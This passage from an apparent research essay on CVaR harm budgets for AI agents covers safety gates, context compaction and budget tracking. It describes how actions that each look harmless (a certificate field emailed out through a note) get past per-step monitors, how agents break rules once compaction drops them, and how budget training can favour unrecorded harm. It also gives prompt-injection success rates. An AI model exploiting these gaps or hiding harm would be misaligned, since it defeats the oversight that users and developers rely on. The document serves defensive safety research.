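A limit on the average of the per-prompt CVaRs, the quantity that Liu and colleagues maximise, gives the developer an incentive to concentrate risk on some of the prompts. Always playing b on 60% of prompts and a on the rest gives an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2, which meets the limit. The mean is 7.4, higher than the coin's, but 6% of all runs get nothing, so pooled CVaR is 0.

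### Memory within a single response

When a model writes one response and a scorer grades it at the end, the remaining budget stays at $\eta$ until the last token because no harm accrues before then. Including the budget in the model's input would therefore add nothing.

Chaudhary and colleagues apply a KL penalty at each token, so the penalty accumulates over the response. The state already contains this running total, because the text so far, the policy and the reference model determine it. If the tail depends on reward minus the penalty, the best next token could depend on the total, but the policy would not need added memory to track it.

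The budget can change partway through a response if a scorer grades unfinished responses. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, assume a cost for each partial response, so that the system can flag harm early. They add the remaining budget to the state and update it as Bäuerle and Ott do. The system leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches over possible continuations. A small second network, which takes the model's internal state and the remaining budget as input, can guide the search. Continuations that exhaust the budget get a very large penalty.

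In principle, a model could work out this budget from the text, but it would have to reproduce the cost model's judgements. Supplying the number avoids this. With this method, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses were safe, as were 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Randomising could not help to meet the limit, because it applies to essentially every response rather than to an average or a CVaR.

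### How agents lose track of harm

An agent causes harm through its actions in the outside world, and the harm can depend on how those actions combine. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Only the email leaks anything, and it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the note came from. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a similar case and argues that a safety system checking each action on its own would probably approve all of them.

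Yu and colleagues also calculate how often a safety gate that lacks an episode's history must block harmless actions. Suppose a share $p$ of episodes would end in a harmful action, and the gate cannot tell them from the harmless ones. To keep the share of harmful episodes at or below $d$, the gate must block the same action in at least $1-d/p$ of the harmless episodes. If 20% of episodes would be harmful and the limit is 5%, it must block at least three quarters of the harmless ones.

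They tested such gates by replaying 984 recorded episodes from each of two agents with 14 billion parameters. A gate that limited the rate of harm per step met its limit easily, because one harmful action among many harmless ones gives a low rate. But in three of the four settings reported, harm occurred in as many episodes with this gate as with no gate (13.3% or 22.5%). Gates that counted harm over the whole episode stayed within their limits on average, but at strict limits they stopped almost every episode.

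Agents finished more tasks when the scorer received only the records connected to a proposed action than when it received all of them, but a random selection of the same size worked about as well. In constructed examples, though, the connected records helped avoid stopping harmless work.

#### Summaries that omit the rules

When a long task outgrows the context window, the software that runs the agent usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the models were instructed to include constraints in their summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary,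 while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the goal and its progress from its files, while the rules exist only in the context. They did not test a tally of past harm, but it would probably be at similar risk because the agent does not need it to finish the task.

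Models can break a rule when compaction removes it from their context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, a long series of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it with the full history in context. After one compaction to a deliberately short summary, they broke it in 30% of episodes. For a rule against purchases above $100, the rate rose by 43 percentage points. Copying the rules back into the context after each compaction, which takes about 47 tokens, returned the rate to zero. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) similarly proposes storing the user's constraints separately.

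A harm budget changes after every harmful step, so an old copy would be wrong. The software has to update the number outside the summary and insert the new value each time. This takes little work, because Bäuerle and Ott's result means that one number is enough, provided the summary preserves the rest of the state.

#### Harm that the agent cannot see

An agent's record of the harm it has caused may be wrong. For example, it may not learn that a file it deleted was someone's only copy. The earlier two-step example, where working fast earns 1 and adds a harm of 1, shows how much an imperfect record reduces what an agent can earn. Let the limit on CVaR at α = 0.5 be 1.05. An agent that knows whether the first step caused harm can earn 0.525 on average, and one that knows nothing can earn 0.05. If its record is wrong 10% of the time, in either direction, it can earn 0.25. It then works fast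 on only half the occasions when the record shows no harm, because some of those records are wrong. If the limit were exactly 1, the agent could never work fast if its record had any chance of missing a harm.

#### Separate sessions

A per-episode budget doesn't carry over between episodes, so a user who divides a job among ten sessions gets a full budget in each. Because CVaR is coherent, the CVaR of the total harm cannot exceed the sum of the sessions' CVaRs, but this bound can be very loose. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 1. At α = 0.01, each has a CVaR of 1, so the bound is 10. If the sessions are independent, the CVaR of the total is only about 1.4. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, it is 10. A developer who doesn't know which case applies and wants to keep the total CVaR at or below 1 has to limit each session's CVaR to 0.1.

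A shared record avoids this waste. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) defines a risk total that carries over from one iteration of an agent's loop to the next, with a threshold for halting the agent. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), 500 questions share one budget for tool calls, and each prompt includes the number of questions answered and calls made so far. A harm budget shared across users would work the same way, but one user's session could use up the next user's allowance.

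### Agents with a budget

Several methods already give agents a resource budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the number of used and remaining tool calls to the agent's context at every step. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) includes the remaining calls and tokens in the state, which applies Bäuerle and Ott's construction to compute use. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats tool use under a hard spending limit as a series of decisions, each based on the text so far.

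*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the theory's harm budget. Its system scores the harm of each step and subtracts it from a budget for the whole episode. Before each action, it samples several possible results and averages the worst of them, giving more weight to the more harmful ones. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and tries another, and after repeated failures it stops with a safe reply. It compares the budget only with the next step's risk, so an early action may use up budget that would have been more useful for a later one.

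On GPT-5.2, the method cut the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks from 69.8% to 48.4%. Removing the part that links each step to earlier ones raised the attacks' success rate by 5 to 22 percentage points across four models. This suggests that memory helped, but results on failures this common are weak evidence about rare ones. Tighter budgets made the system reject more harmless steps.

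Showing a model its budget does not ensure that it plans well. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, told five leading models how much they had used so far and asked them to predict how much more they would need. In all twenty combinations of model and task, underestimates were more common than overestimates. In runs that failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget. These budgets were for tokens, money, time and storage space, so forecasts of harm could be better or worse. A policy trained with the budget in its state might learn to respond well without making an explicit forecast, but a model that only reads the budget in its prompt has to work out how to respond.

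### Objections to the best policy

A budget-tracking policy allows more harm later if the start was uneventful. This is reasonable for spending money, but most people would reject it for leaking secrets or deleting data. Training with a budget can also favour harm that goes unrecorded, because such harm uses up none of the budget. Letting the agent earn back its budget by repairing damage could add another loophole, which Yu and colleagues rule out by counting every recorded harm, even if the agent later recovers from it.

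Developers can restrict the policy in several ways, but each has a price. The table applies them to the two-step example.

| Rule | What the agent does at the second step | Average earned | Average harm | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of total harm at most 1 | Works fast after a harmless first step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with average harm at most 0.75 | Works fast half the time after a harmless first step | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
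| Average harm at the second step at most 0.5, no memory | Works fast half the time, whatever happened before | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lowest nested CVaR of harm minus earnings, with earnings weighted below 1 | Always works carefully | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, with earnings weighted above 1 | Always works fast | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Tightening the limit on average harm makes the agent spend less of its unused budget, but also lowers its earnings. Limiting harm at each step removes the link between past and future harm, but makes the tail fatter. If nested CVaR is applied to a single objective that combines harm and earnings, the agent ignores the first step and makes the same choice every time. A separate limit on nested CVaR would still let the agent spend its unused budget.

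Of these options, limiting average harm alongside the CVaR limit seems the most sensible default for harms a developer can tolerate in small amounts. For harms that should not be allowed in any amount, a rule that applies regardless of the remaining budget is simpler and requires no memory of past harm.

Coin tosses raise a question of fairness, because when a policy plays b 30% of the time, three users in ten face a 10% risk of getting nothing and the others face none. However, a fresh toss gives everyone the same 3% risk beforehand, and any model that samples its answers already treats users differently by chance. With sorting by prompt, anyone who sends a prompt from the risky group faces a 10% risk every time. If the sorting depends on topic or dialect instead of a hash, that risk could fall on one group of people. Applying the limit to each prompt separately prevents this, but the policy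 then needs coin tosses again.

Random choices also make accidents harder to investigate, because rerunning the task may not reproduce the failure. Recording the random number mostly solves this problem.

### An experiment with four agents

None of the work on agent budgets described here separates the value of randomness from the value of memory under a CVaR limit. An experiment could separate them by training four versions of one model.

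| Agent | Random number, fixed for the episode | Remaining harm budget at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No |
| Coin-holding | Yes | No |
| Budget-tracking | No | Yes |
| Combined | Yes | Yes |

In testing, all four agents would run at temperature zero and see only the current turn, so the two numbers would be their only added randomness and memory. A fifth agent would keep its full text and sample normally. This agent matters most for practice, because if it did as well as the combined agent, ordinary deployment would already provide the randomness and memory that the theory requires.

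The task needs harm that accumulates partly by chance. Lin and colleagues' Warehouse environment, in which an agent manages stock for 24 simulated weeks over 12 turns, could be adapted by scoring the harm of each shortage. With only a few stock levels and whole-number harm scores, the experimenter could calculate the best possible policy by working backwards and measure how far each agent falls short of it.

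Each agent would get the same number of training episodes and the same limit on the CVaR of total harm. The main result would be the average reward of the agents that stay within that limit when tested on new episodes. At α = 0.05, a test of 10,000 episodes puts 500 in the tail. Getting 500 tail episodes at α = 0.001 would take 500,000 episodes, and the coin would probably matter less there, because its advantage shrinks as α gets smaller.

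Varying the conditions would test the explanations as well as the agents:

- **Prompts.** With a limit on pooled CVaR, the coin should help when every episode starts from the same prompt and add little when prompts vary. With a limit on each prompt, it should help in both cases.
- **History.** The fifth agent should match the combined agent while its context is intact, and fall behind if compaction removes the record of harm.
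- **Errors in the record.** The advantage of tracking the budget should shrink as the simulator hides more of the harm.
- **A false budget.** Some agents would receive the budget from a different episode. If they did as well as the budget-tracking agent, the benefit would come from the reminder and not from the number.

The experimenter should also measure how much avoidable harm each agent does late in an episode, separately for episodes that began with and without harm. An agent could get the highest average reward because it does harm that the constraint still allows, and a developer would want to know that before choosing it.
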